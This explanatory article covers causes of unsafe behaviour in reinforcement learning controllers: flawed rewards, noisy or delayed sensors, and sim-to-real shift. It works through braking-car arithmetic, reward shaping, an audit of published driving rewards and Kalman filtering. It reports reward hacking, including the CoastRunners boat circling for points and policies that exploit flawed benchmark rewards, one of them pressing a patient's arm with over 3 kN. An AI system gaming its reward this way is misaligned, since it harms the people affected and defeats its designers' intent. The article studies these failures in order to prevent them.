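# Flawed rewards, noisy sensors and changed environments as causes of unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning controllers

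## How a reinforcement learning controller works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Engineers use it to control physical systems such as cars, drones, walking robots and insulin pumps. A reinforcement learning (RL) controller is a learned rule that repeatedly reads sensors and chooses an action. The designers write a scoring formula, called the reward, rather than the rule itself. A training algorithm then searches for the rule that collects the most reward.

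An RL controller can become unsafe because its reward does not match what the designers want, because its sensors measure the system's state inaccurately, or because the environment it operates in differs from the one it was trained in.

### The control loop

In each pass through the loop, the sensors first produce an observation, which is distinct from the state, the true condition of the system. The policy, which is learned, maps the observation to an action. The action then changes the system according to its dynamics, an often probabilistic rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. During training, the controller also receives a number called the reward at each step. A finished policy usually runs without the reward, so nothing in the loop detects when its behaviour has become bad.

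Control engineers call the environment the plant, and they minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In work on safety, "cost" more narrowly means a count of unsafe events, separate from the reward.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot trained to follow joystick commands. The controller observes 45 numbers, which give the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of every joint, and the command. Its action is a set of target angles for 12 joints, which a conventional low-level controller converts into motor torques. The reward adds points for matching the commanded velocity and deducts them for slips, falls and high torque. None of the 45 numbers measures how slippery the floor is, although this greatly affects how the robot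 walks.

A simpler system makes the arithmetic easier. A car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can decelerate it at 6 m/s², and its policy applies them fully once the range sensor reads 35 m. A car at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, here 400/12 = 33.3 m, which leaves 1.7 m to spare. The stop takes 3.3 seconds. The state consists of the true distance and speed, the observation includes the range reading, and the action is to brake or not. Suppose that training produced the 35 m threshold because the reward favours short journeys, and therefore late braking, but deducts points for hitting the obstacle.

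### The decision process in symbols

Researchers model the loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R(s, a), and dynamics P(s′ | s, a). The dynamics give the probability that state s′ follows when the controller takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The car fits this description because how it reached its current distance and speed doesn't affect what happens next. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

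Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds.

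That is shorter than the car's stop. If the car starts braking at 33 m instead of 35 m, it hits the obstacle 3 seconds (30 steps) later at 2 m/s. At the moment of decision, the penalty for that collision has a weight of 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, in the return. With γ = 0.99 the weight is 0.74. A designer who picks the lower value reduces the weighted penalty for braking slightly late by more than two thirds, perhaps without thinking of γ as a safety setting.

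Training maximises the expected return, J(π) = E[G], averaged over starting states and any randomness in the dynamics and the policy. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return when the controller starts in state s and follows π. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance. A car still doing 20 m/s at 30 m from the obstacle earns a good reward because it is making fast progress, but the value of its state is poor because no available action can now prevent contact.

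Value also obeys a recursion, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], which lets an algorithm estimate it from experience one step at a time. In the methods Murphy describes as actor-critic, the algorithm runs the current policy, records what happened, and compares the outcomes with the value estimate. It then raises the probability of the actions that did better than the estimate. Naik and colleagues used PPO, a popular algorithm that also limits how much each update can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

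All this assumes that the policy sees the state. When it sees only an observation, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, with an extra rule O(o | s) for what the sensors report in each state. The ideal controller would continually update a probability for every state the system might be in. Murphy calls the exact computation intractable, and designers generally feed the policy its last few observations or give it a memory instead.

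### Adding a safety budget

A designer can put safety into the reward as a penalty, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can then outweigh it. If contact takes away 100 points and each second saved earns 1, training will favour a policy that causes one extra collision per thousand approaches if it saves more than a tenth of a second per approach on average. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue that for many applications it is more convenient to specify constraints alongside the reward than to shape all behaviour through the reward. Their example is a factory robot arm that must not injure the people working near it while it learns to assemble a product.

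The standard formulation, which they credit to Altman's work of 1999, is the constrained MDP. It adds a cost function C(s, a) and a budget d. The expected total cost J_C(π) works like the expected return, with costs in place of rewards, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Suppose the cost for the car is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, the episode ends on contact, and there is no discounting. Then J_C(π) is the probability of a collision in one approach, and a budget of 0.001 allows an average of at most one collision per thousand approaches. The controller may not exceed this budget, however much time doing so would save.

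The budget is still an average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy may satisfy it in expectation while producing isolated unsafe actions. Designers also write the cost function, and it can misstate the danger just as a reward can misstate the goal.

### Safety failure and poor performance

The simplest definition of safety divides a system's states into safe and unsafe, and requires the controller to keep the system out of the unsafe states. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the example of an oven whose temperature must stay below 400°F, so any temperature at or above that is unsafe. Stability is another common requirement. If a self-balancing scooter leans further and further, its controller is unsafe in this sense even if the rider has not fallen off yet.

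Poor performance means a low score on the task without an unsafe event. For example, a car that stops 15 m short of the obstacle and creeps forward performs poorly, while a car that reaches the obstacle quickly but hits it at 2 m/s has failed on safety.

Task performance and safety can conflict. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds, each with a performance function that covers both. There, a program that does nothing is safe, yet it can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A single score can therefore hide a safety failure behind good task performance, which is a reason to report safety cost separately.

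Methods described as "safe" also differ in how strictly they enforce constraints. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. At the strongest, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. At the middle level, it satisfies them with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, the method only encourages compliance, through a penalty or a limit on expected total cost. The constrained MDP belongs to the weakest level. The car's 1.7 m, by contrast, would be a guarantee at every step if the sensor, brakes and road behaved exactly as assumed.

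*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another implementation error. This definition excludes deliberate misuse and focuses on where in the design process the error occurred.

### Why training usually happens in a simulator

Reinforcement learning takes many trials, and some of the errors made along the way are harmful. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with worn parts, dangerous falls and a person standing by to set the robot upright. *SLAC* (2025), a paper on robots that move about and handle objects, adds that popular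 algorithms can need billions of samples and that unsafe behaviour often occurs during training.

A fall in a simulator does no damage. Many copies of the robot can practise at once, faster than real time, and the exact state is available, so the reward can use quantities that no sensor on the real robot measures. Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for a total of 250 million steps. This took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, including 3 minutes to compile the code. One of the resulting policies, trained with randomly varied floor friction (a form of domain randomization), then controlled a real robot as it walked over concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand without falling.

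Controllers are usually trained in simulation, but not always. *SLAC* treats learning on the physical robot as the other main approach. Its method uses simulation only to prepare a suitable set of actions before the robot learns its task in the real world.

Simulators are convenient, but they rely on assumptions about the world that may be wrong. Bao and colleagues trace simulator errors to causes including motors that respond late or saturate, contact and friction with the ground, and the numerical methods that approximate the physics. A controller may also be used in conditions that nobody simulated. Naik and colleagues took a policy trained only on flat ground, with no random variation, and tested it in an indoor facility that imitates the lunar surface. On flat ground, it did about as well as the policies with more varied training. But the robot fell in nine of ten trials when it crossed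 the side of a slope, a weakness that tests on flat ground would not have revealed.

### Three mismatches

The faults become easier to compare when the problem that the designers want solved stands next to the one that training solves:

- wanted: maximise E[R*(s₀, a₀) + γR*(s₁, a₁) + …] under the dynamics P_real, with the policy acting on the true state;
- solved: maximise E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + …] under the dynamics P_train, with a policy that will have to act on observations.

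The proxy reward, R, is the score the controller trains on. The true reward, R\*, is the score that would express what the designers want. Any difference between them is reward misspecification. Leike and colleagues could write down both functions because they had built the environments themselves. In a real application, they say, R\* is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the designer nor the controller has access to it. The car's proxy rewards speed and penalises contact. Its designers presumably also wanted a decent margin for error, but the formula doesn't reward one.

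The observation oₜ differs from the state sₜ. In the simplest case, oₜ = sₜ + eₜ, where eₜ is sensor noise. Sensor noise here includes random scatter, constant bias, delay and missing readings. The controller acts on the observation, so the car brakes when the reading is 35 m, whatever the true distance is.

When the training dynamics, P_train, differ from the real dynamics, P_real, the same action in the same state can lead to a different next state. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) calls this a next-state gap. It is a form of deployment shift, which is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. When training took place in a simulator, the shift is called the sim-to-real gap. The car's figure of 6 m/s², for example, holds only for particular tyres on a particular road. The mismatch also affects safety budgets. *Sampling-Based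 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the constrained problem with both reward and cost evaluated under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A policy that meets its collision budget in simulation may therefore exceed it in the real environment.

Da and colleagues treat actions as a separate category, as do Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks in which experimenters can disturb the observation, reward, action or environment. In this scheme, a brake that responds late to a correct command is a fault in the action. It can also be classified more simply as a fault in the dynamics, provided the dynamics are defined as covering everything from the command to the next state.

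The three causes can overlap. If a range sensor reads 1 m too long both in the simulator and on the road, the observation is wrong but the conditions have not shifted, and the controller may learn during training to compensate by braking earlier. If the simulated sensor had no error, the same 1 m error on the road is both a sensing fault and a deployment shift. A test designed for these two problems can also miss a reward mismatch. Da and colleagues measure the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, using the same measure for both. If that measure is a flawed proxy reward, a policy that exploits the flaw equally well in both settings has a gap of zero, even though it is unsafe in both.

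### Where researchers disagree

Most researchers accept that all three faults occur. Brunke and colleagues list imperfect models, noisy sensors and poorly characterised surroundings together in their opening paragraph. However, Gu and colleagues observe that existing robust policies typically address only one type of disruption. Researchers disagree about which fault deserves attention first and where to apply the remedy.

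One approach is to start with the reward, because a controller that pursues the wrong goal stays dangerous however well it sees. Another is to start with perception, because every decision depends on an estimate of the state. A third is to improve the simulator, or to train the policy to tolerate the simulator's errors. A fourth is to assume that the policy will never be fully trustworthy and add a safety filter that has itself been checked. The filter examines each proposed action at run time and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

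## Flawed reward functions as the main danger

Accurate sensors and an accurate simulator make training more effective, but they do not correct a flawed reward. If harmful behaviour earns a higher total proxy reward than good behaviour, even a controller that observes the true state and was trained under the true dynamics will consistently behave harmfully.

The other remedies also depend on someone correctly stating what counts as harm. A safety filter needs a definition of the unsafe states, falsification needs a requirement to test against, and a constrained MDP needs a cost function. A designer who overlooked some harm when writing the reward may well overlook it again there. Engineers can measure sensor and simulator errors by comparing a range reading with a tape measure or a simulated fall with a real one, but they have no comparable way to measure errors in a reward. Knox, Allievi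 and colleagues (2022) report in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that they found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects.

### Three kinds of reward error

A reward has the wrong weights when it contains the right terms in the wrong proportions. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the proportions matter. The researchers trained three policies in simulation for the same small four-rotor drone. All three rewards give points for staying airborne, being near the target position, moving slowly and holding the right orientation, and deduct points for abrupt changes in motor commands. The researchers adjusted the weights, the steepness of each term and the limits at which a training episode ends to produce a fast "acrobatic"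 policy, a moderate one and a slow one for inspecting infrastructure. The acrobatic settings would be wrong for an inspection drone, even though the reward includes all the relevant terms.

A reward uses the wrong measure when one of its terms is meant to measure progress toward the right goal but measures something else. For example, a car might earn points for the fraction of its route it covers. A car that always stops halfway would then earn the same average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

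A reward can also measure only part of the system that the controller affects. If a driving reward has a term for progress and none for passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. A reward can also miss effects outside the device. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems*, give the example of a learning thermostat. As it warms a house, other appliances may use more electricity and the occupants may change how they dress, which affects the temperature. A reward based on room temperature alone leaves out the electricity bill.

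### The price of a crash

The consequences of wrong weights are the easiest to calculate. Suppose a driving reward gives +1 for each metre and −1,000 for each collision, without discounting. A car that stands still scores 0, so driving scores higher than standing still whenever collisions are more than 1 km apart on average. A car that crashes every 1.1 km has 100 collisions over 110 km. It gains 110,000 points for distance and loses 100,000 for collisions, which leaves a score of 10,000.

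Preventing the car from standing still doesn't solve the problem. In an hour at 50 km/h with a collision every 10 km, it scores 50,000 − 5,000 = 45,000. At 60 km/h with a collision every 5 km, it scores 60,000 − 12,000 = 48,000. Training therefore favours the faster policy, which has 12 collisions an hour instead of 5.

### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to published research. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the team asked the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. For nine of the ten papers, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three drives: one that goes well until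 the car crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches the destination.

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. The table shows two of these seven and one of the two that passed the test. The roundabout task also runs in CARLA, an open driving simulator. LeTS-Drive is a method for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
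|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout task (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It subtracts 2 points when the car has fully left its lane. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the reward subtracts 0.00002 points when the car is a total wreck, which is as much as it gives for 0.02 mm of progress.

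For the two rewards that passed, the team calculated how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability p of arriving at which a gamble between arrival and a crash scores the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With the LeTS-Drive reward, each arrival scores 89 points more than staying parked, and each crash scores 2,222 points less. About 25 arrivals therefore pay for one crash. The routes are only 40 m long, so the break-even point is one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the terms listed there add up to about −2,342, and only that figure gives the published result.)

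For comparison, the team estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying the age group's collision rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, would allow a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. These figures imply roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenagers and 75,000 km for the age group as a whole. To require 75,000 km per collision, the simple reward of +1 per metre would need a crash penalty of 75 million.

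All ten rewards also lacked at least one thing the team considered essential to good driving, such as passenger experience or obeying the law.

The audit covers research prototypes in simulators, and one of the nine was a racing game, which should not be held to road standards. In all three rows of the table, arrival scores higher than a crash, so the reward still favours arriving safely when the policy can do so. The flaw matters when the controller cannot eliminate the risk of a collision, as is normally the case on a road.

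Another argument for low penalties is that an untrained policy crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can begin with a competent policy, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its full weight as driving improves.

### The circling bicycle and the shaping theorem

Researchers knew the dangers of rewarding progress long before these driving papers. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. To speed up learning, they added a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles. For example, with a reward of 1 point per metre of progress, each lap of a circle 10 m across would earn 10 points on the half that approaches the goal and lose none on the way back.

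Such an addition, meant to guide learning, is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this works, add up the extra rewards over a whole run, discounting as usual:

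(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. The controller cannot influence where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount without changing their ranking. For the bicycle, this means that the penalty for riding away must equal the reward for riding closer. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the dynamics.

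The same rule would fix the reward per metre in driving. Let Φ be the number of metres covered so far, dropping to 0 when the episode ends, and let γ = 1. The car gets 1 point per metre as before, but loses all these points at the end. Driving 500 m and then crashing totals 0, the same as staying parked all day, so any collision penalty, however small, makes the crash worse. The per-metre rewards still help during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect on learning as giving the algorithm better initial value estimates.

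*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, reports that most successful applications in robotics do not follow the rule and instead use simpler shaping terms that lack the guarantee. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, for instance by rewarding a central position in the lane or penalising lane changes. A penalty for lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy.

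Shaping also cannot correct a wrong original reward, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy under that reward remains the best for every choice of Φ.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a flawed reward in CoastRunners, a video game in which players race motorboats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers trained a program using the score as its reward, assuming that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20% more than human players. Circling was a good solution to the problem as the reward defined it. Researchers have since produced reward hacking in simulated traffic, epidemic and insulin control.

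### How experts tune rewards

Designers usually find flaws like these by watching the trained policy, then adjust the reward. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

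Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for a small grid world. In it, a simulated creature has to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

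Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and the errors appeared when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose a seemingly sensible ranking: 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks steps at −1. When choosing rewards, 83% of participants rated how good each condition was in itself, and only about 30% considered how rewards add up over time.

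Tuning can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of 22 participants whose rewards could be checked for this, 15 had tried and discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the team trained a simple learner with 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A reward tuned many times may therefore fail when the algorithm or discount factor changes.

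This was a single toy task in a one-hour session, and most participants were students. Professionals with months to work on it would presumably do better. On the other hand, the task was far simpler than driving, and every available algorithm could learn from a correct reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

Many reward flaws show up only in particular surroundings, so it helps to search for surroundings that reveal them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that proposes test roads to the designer of a driving reward. In simulations, this improved the reward more than choosing roads at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. Because flaws can depend on the surroundings, it also makes sense to treat a written reward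 only as evidence of what its designer wants, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues do in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

### Constraints and other ways to avoid setting weights

A safety budget frees the designer from guessing the price of a crash. A common way to train under a budget d is to maximise

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the algorithm adjusts the penalty λ itself. It raises λ while the policy has more collisions than the budget allows and lowers λ when there are fewer. With the reward of +1 per metre, λ would climb past 1,000 and keep climbing until the policy met the budget or stopped driving. The designer chooses only the acceptable collision rate, for which accident statistics offer some guidance.

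However, strict budgets are hard to verify. At one collision per 75,000 km, measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 collisions, or 7.5 million km of driving. At 60 km/h, that would take 125,000 hours, which is feasible only in a simulator. A constraint also corrects only the weights, so if the cost function counts only collisions, the controller can still frighten its passengers without penalty.

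Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms of the reward function share a unit and need no weights. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when a car brakes late, have no official price.

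Yang (2026) argues in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* that a single reward number compresses the designer's knowledge too much. In Yang's method, the designer names a quantity that matters, such as a lander's descent speed, and sets a rough target for it in each state. Training then favours actions that bring the quantity closer to its target. In a simulated obstacle course with moderate wind, the method reached 90% success after about 4,200 steps, compared with 10,000 for PPO trained on an ordinary reward, and kept further from the obstacles. In a simulated landing task with wind, the final success rates were close, at 84.6% and 81.2%. The designer still has to choose the quantities and targets, and a bad choice of either amounts to a wrong measure.

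### Rewards learned from people

People often find it easier to say which of two drives was better than to write a formula for good driving. They can therefore watch pairs of recorded runs and pick the better one, and a neural network learns a reward that gives the preferred runs higher totals. The controller then trains on the network's output. Other methods infer a reward from demonstrations. OpenAI suggested human feedback as a remedy for the boat race, where a small amount might have been enough to stop the boat from circling.

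In principle, comparisons can correct all three kinds of error, because a person who watches a whole run can object to anything visible in it. However, the learned reward is hard to check. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate it fully without knowing the true reward, although tests such as comparing a crash with a parked car still apply. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a partial check by measuring how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours. It warns that this measure may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes.

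Machine learning practitioners usually check a model by measuring its error on held-out data. A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows why this check can fail for a learned reward. The paper compares the learned reward's test error with regret, which is how much true reward the resulting policy loses relative to the best policy. It proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a policy with high regret.

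A small example shows how both statements can hold. Suppose the true reward per step is 0.8 for driving on the road and 0 for driving on the pavement. The learned reward is correct for the road but is 1 for the pavement. If one test sample in a thousand comes from the pavement, the average error is only 0.001. But because the learned reward is higher on the pavement, training produces a policy that drives there all the time and earns no true reward.

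The pavement will score higher than the road only if the learned reward overestimates it by more than 0.8. If one sample in a thousand comes from the pavement, this adds at least 0.0008 to the average error, so a test error below 0.0008 would rule this failure out. If only one sample in a million came from the pavement, the error would have to be a thousand times lower. The designer seldom knows which threshold applies, because it depends on how rarely the data include the behaviour that the controller will later learn. In control, the data may contain very few examples of the most dangerous behaviour, since people avoid it.

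One common precaution is to penalise the policy for departing too far from a reference policy whose behaviour the data cover. The same paper proves that similar problems persist with such penalties. The theorem shows that these problems can occur, which is a reason not to rely on test error alone, but it does not establish how often they occur or how well learned rewards work in practice.

### Rewards written by language models

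Language models now automate the trial and error of designing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a language model writes several reward functions as code, an algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful one based on the results. In one run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The best of the eight initial reward functions produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

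According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, such rewards typically score far better than those written by people. The study compared six methods on four collections of simulated robot tasks, then built two better methods from simple components. Two of its researchers watched videos of the resulting policies and rated whether each one did the task and whether it did so in the way they expected.

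High scores did not ensure good behaviour. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well. The benchmark's reward was therefore flawed, and the language models' rewards had helped the policies exploit it. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

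The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it gives no reliable estimate of how common such failures are. The force on the arm, however, was measured and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

Some of the methods replace the benchmark score with a second model that uses images of the robot to judge whether it has completed the task. The raters' judgements of completion correlated well with the benchmark score for a robot arm handling objects (0.78) but poorly for assistance to patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26), where success depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force. The researchers expect automated judges to have the same trouble and recommend giving them the relevant measurements as well as the images, which requires someone to know in advance that force matters.

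## Noisy sensors and wrong state estimates as the main danger

A controller with a perfect reward can still cause harm if its sensors measure the state incorrectly. The braking policy described earlier stops the car with 1.7 m to spare when the range reading is correct. If the reading is 2 m too long, the car starts braking 33 m from the obstacle instead of 35 m and hits it at 2 m/s, even though the reward, the brakes and the road are all as the designers assumed.

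Other safeguards depend on the same readings. Suppose engineers add a safety filter that brakes at the last possible moment, when the measured distance equals the stopping distance of 33.3 m. The true distance is only 31.3 m, so a car that relies on the filter hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s. A collision budget doesn't help either if the readings were accurate during training, because the policy did not learn to leave room for sensor error.

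A wrong action also leaves the controller in a worse state, from which it has to choose its next action. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next.

### Scatter, bias, delay and dropout

Random scatter varies from one reading to the next and averages out to zero. Averaging n independent readings reduces the typical error by a factor of √n, but it takes time. If the car's sensor gives ten readings a second, the mean of the last five is on average 0.2 seconds out of date. At 20 m/s the car covers 4 m in that time, so the averaged distance is about 4 m too long, more than twice the safety margin.

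The error from a delayed reading grows with speed. A distance reading that is 0.1 seconds old is 2 m too long at 20 m/s and 0.5 m too long at 5 m/s. For the braking car, a delay of 0.085 seconds uses up the whole margin.

Bias is a constant offset, so taking more readings from the same sensor doesn't reduce it. Engineers can detect it only with independent information, such as a second sensor or a known distance.

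Dropout means missing readings, and its effect depends on what the software puts in their place. If the software records a missing distance as zero, the car brakes at once, but if it repeats the last value, say 40 m, the car never brakes and hits the obstacle.

Several of these errors can occur together. *Everything Worked. That Was the Problem* (2026) is an engineer's account of more than a year spent on controllers that balance a ball on a moving cart. Two cheap distance sensors tracked the ball. Vibration from the ball hitting the walls made them return zeros or out-of-range values, or freeze without warning. Most of the distance values in the recorded training data were zero. The control loop ran 50 times a second, but the sensors produced a new value only about 12 times a second, so each reading repeated four or five times. Policies that received a history of past readings did worse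 than policies without one, which the engineer attributes to the history mixing stale distances with up-to-date motor readings.

### How feedback carries an error forward

A self-balancing scooter shows how differently these errors behave in a feedback loop. Suppose its tilt x, in degrees, grows by 20% per control step if nothing corrects it, and the controller subtracts 0.7 times the measured tilt. With a sensor error e, the tilt follows:

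xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.7(xₜ + eₜ) = 0.5xₜ − 0.7eₜ

With an accurate sensor, the tilt halves at every step. If the sensor always reads 1° too high, a scooter that starts upright tilts to −0.7°, then −1.05°, and settles at −1.4°, which is larger than the sensor error. Independent random errors with a typical size of 1° cause a typical tilt of only 0.8°, because successive errors partly cancel.

Delay can be worse than either. If the readings arrive one step late, the scooter sways but settles. With a two-step delay, the swings grow by about 6% per step until it falls over, even though every reading was exact when the sensor took it. If the software records a dropout as zero tilt, the controller makes no correction during the dropout, and a tilt of 1° grows to 6.2° in ten steps.

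### Estimating the state from unreliable readings

A controller can do better than trust its latest reading. In a partially observable MDP, the ideal controller's running probabilities for the states form its belief, b(s). After an action a and a new observation o, the controller updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the dynamics to predict where the system has moved. The factor O(o | s′) then raises the probability of states where the sensor would be likely to give that reading. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The belief retains everything in the history that matters for the future, so an optimal policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

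Suppose the car's range sensor has a 0.1% chance of having frozen. While the car is moving, a working sensor repeats its exact previous reading only 1% of the time, whereas a frozen one always does. After one repeat, the probability that the sensor has frozen rises to 9%. After a second, it is 91%. A policy that receives only the latest reading cannot distinguish a frozen sensor from a working one.

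When the dynamics are linear and all the random errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the belief is also Gaussian, and a mean and a variance describe it completely. The Kalman filter keeps these up to date. For a single quantity such as distance, it first predicts the new value from the dynamics and then corrects the prediction with the reading:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction)

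Here P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the sensor error. If the predicted distance is 36 m with a typical error of 1 m, and the sensor reads 41 m with a typical error of 2 m, then K = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The new estimate is 37 m, with a typical error of 0.9 m. Because the prediction accounts for the car's motion, the filter avoids the 4 m lag of simple averaging.

The filter does not remove an unknown bias. If the sensor always reads 2 m too long, the estimate also ends up 2 m too long, while the calculated variance remains small.

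A second type of sensor can reveal errors in the first. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a wooden block about 7 cm wide, then ran the policy on a real arm. The camera's estimate of the block's position was sometimes wrong by more than 2 cm. These errors looked the same as real movement, and the arm moved back and forth near the block without pushing it. The researchers then used touch sensors in the fingertips. While these detected no contact, the block should not have been moving, so the system could hold its position estimate steady.

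### Designing the estimator and the controller separately

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a cost that grows with the square of the state and the action. In this problem, engineers can design the best estimator and the best policy for a known state separately, and combining the two gives the best possible controller. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, presents the solution as linear feedback combined with state estimation. The controller treats the estimate as if it were the true state, a principle called certainty equivalence. Engineers have used the method in the space programme and in aircraft design.

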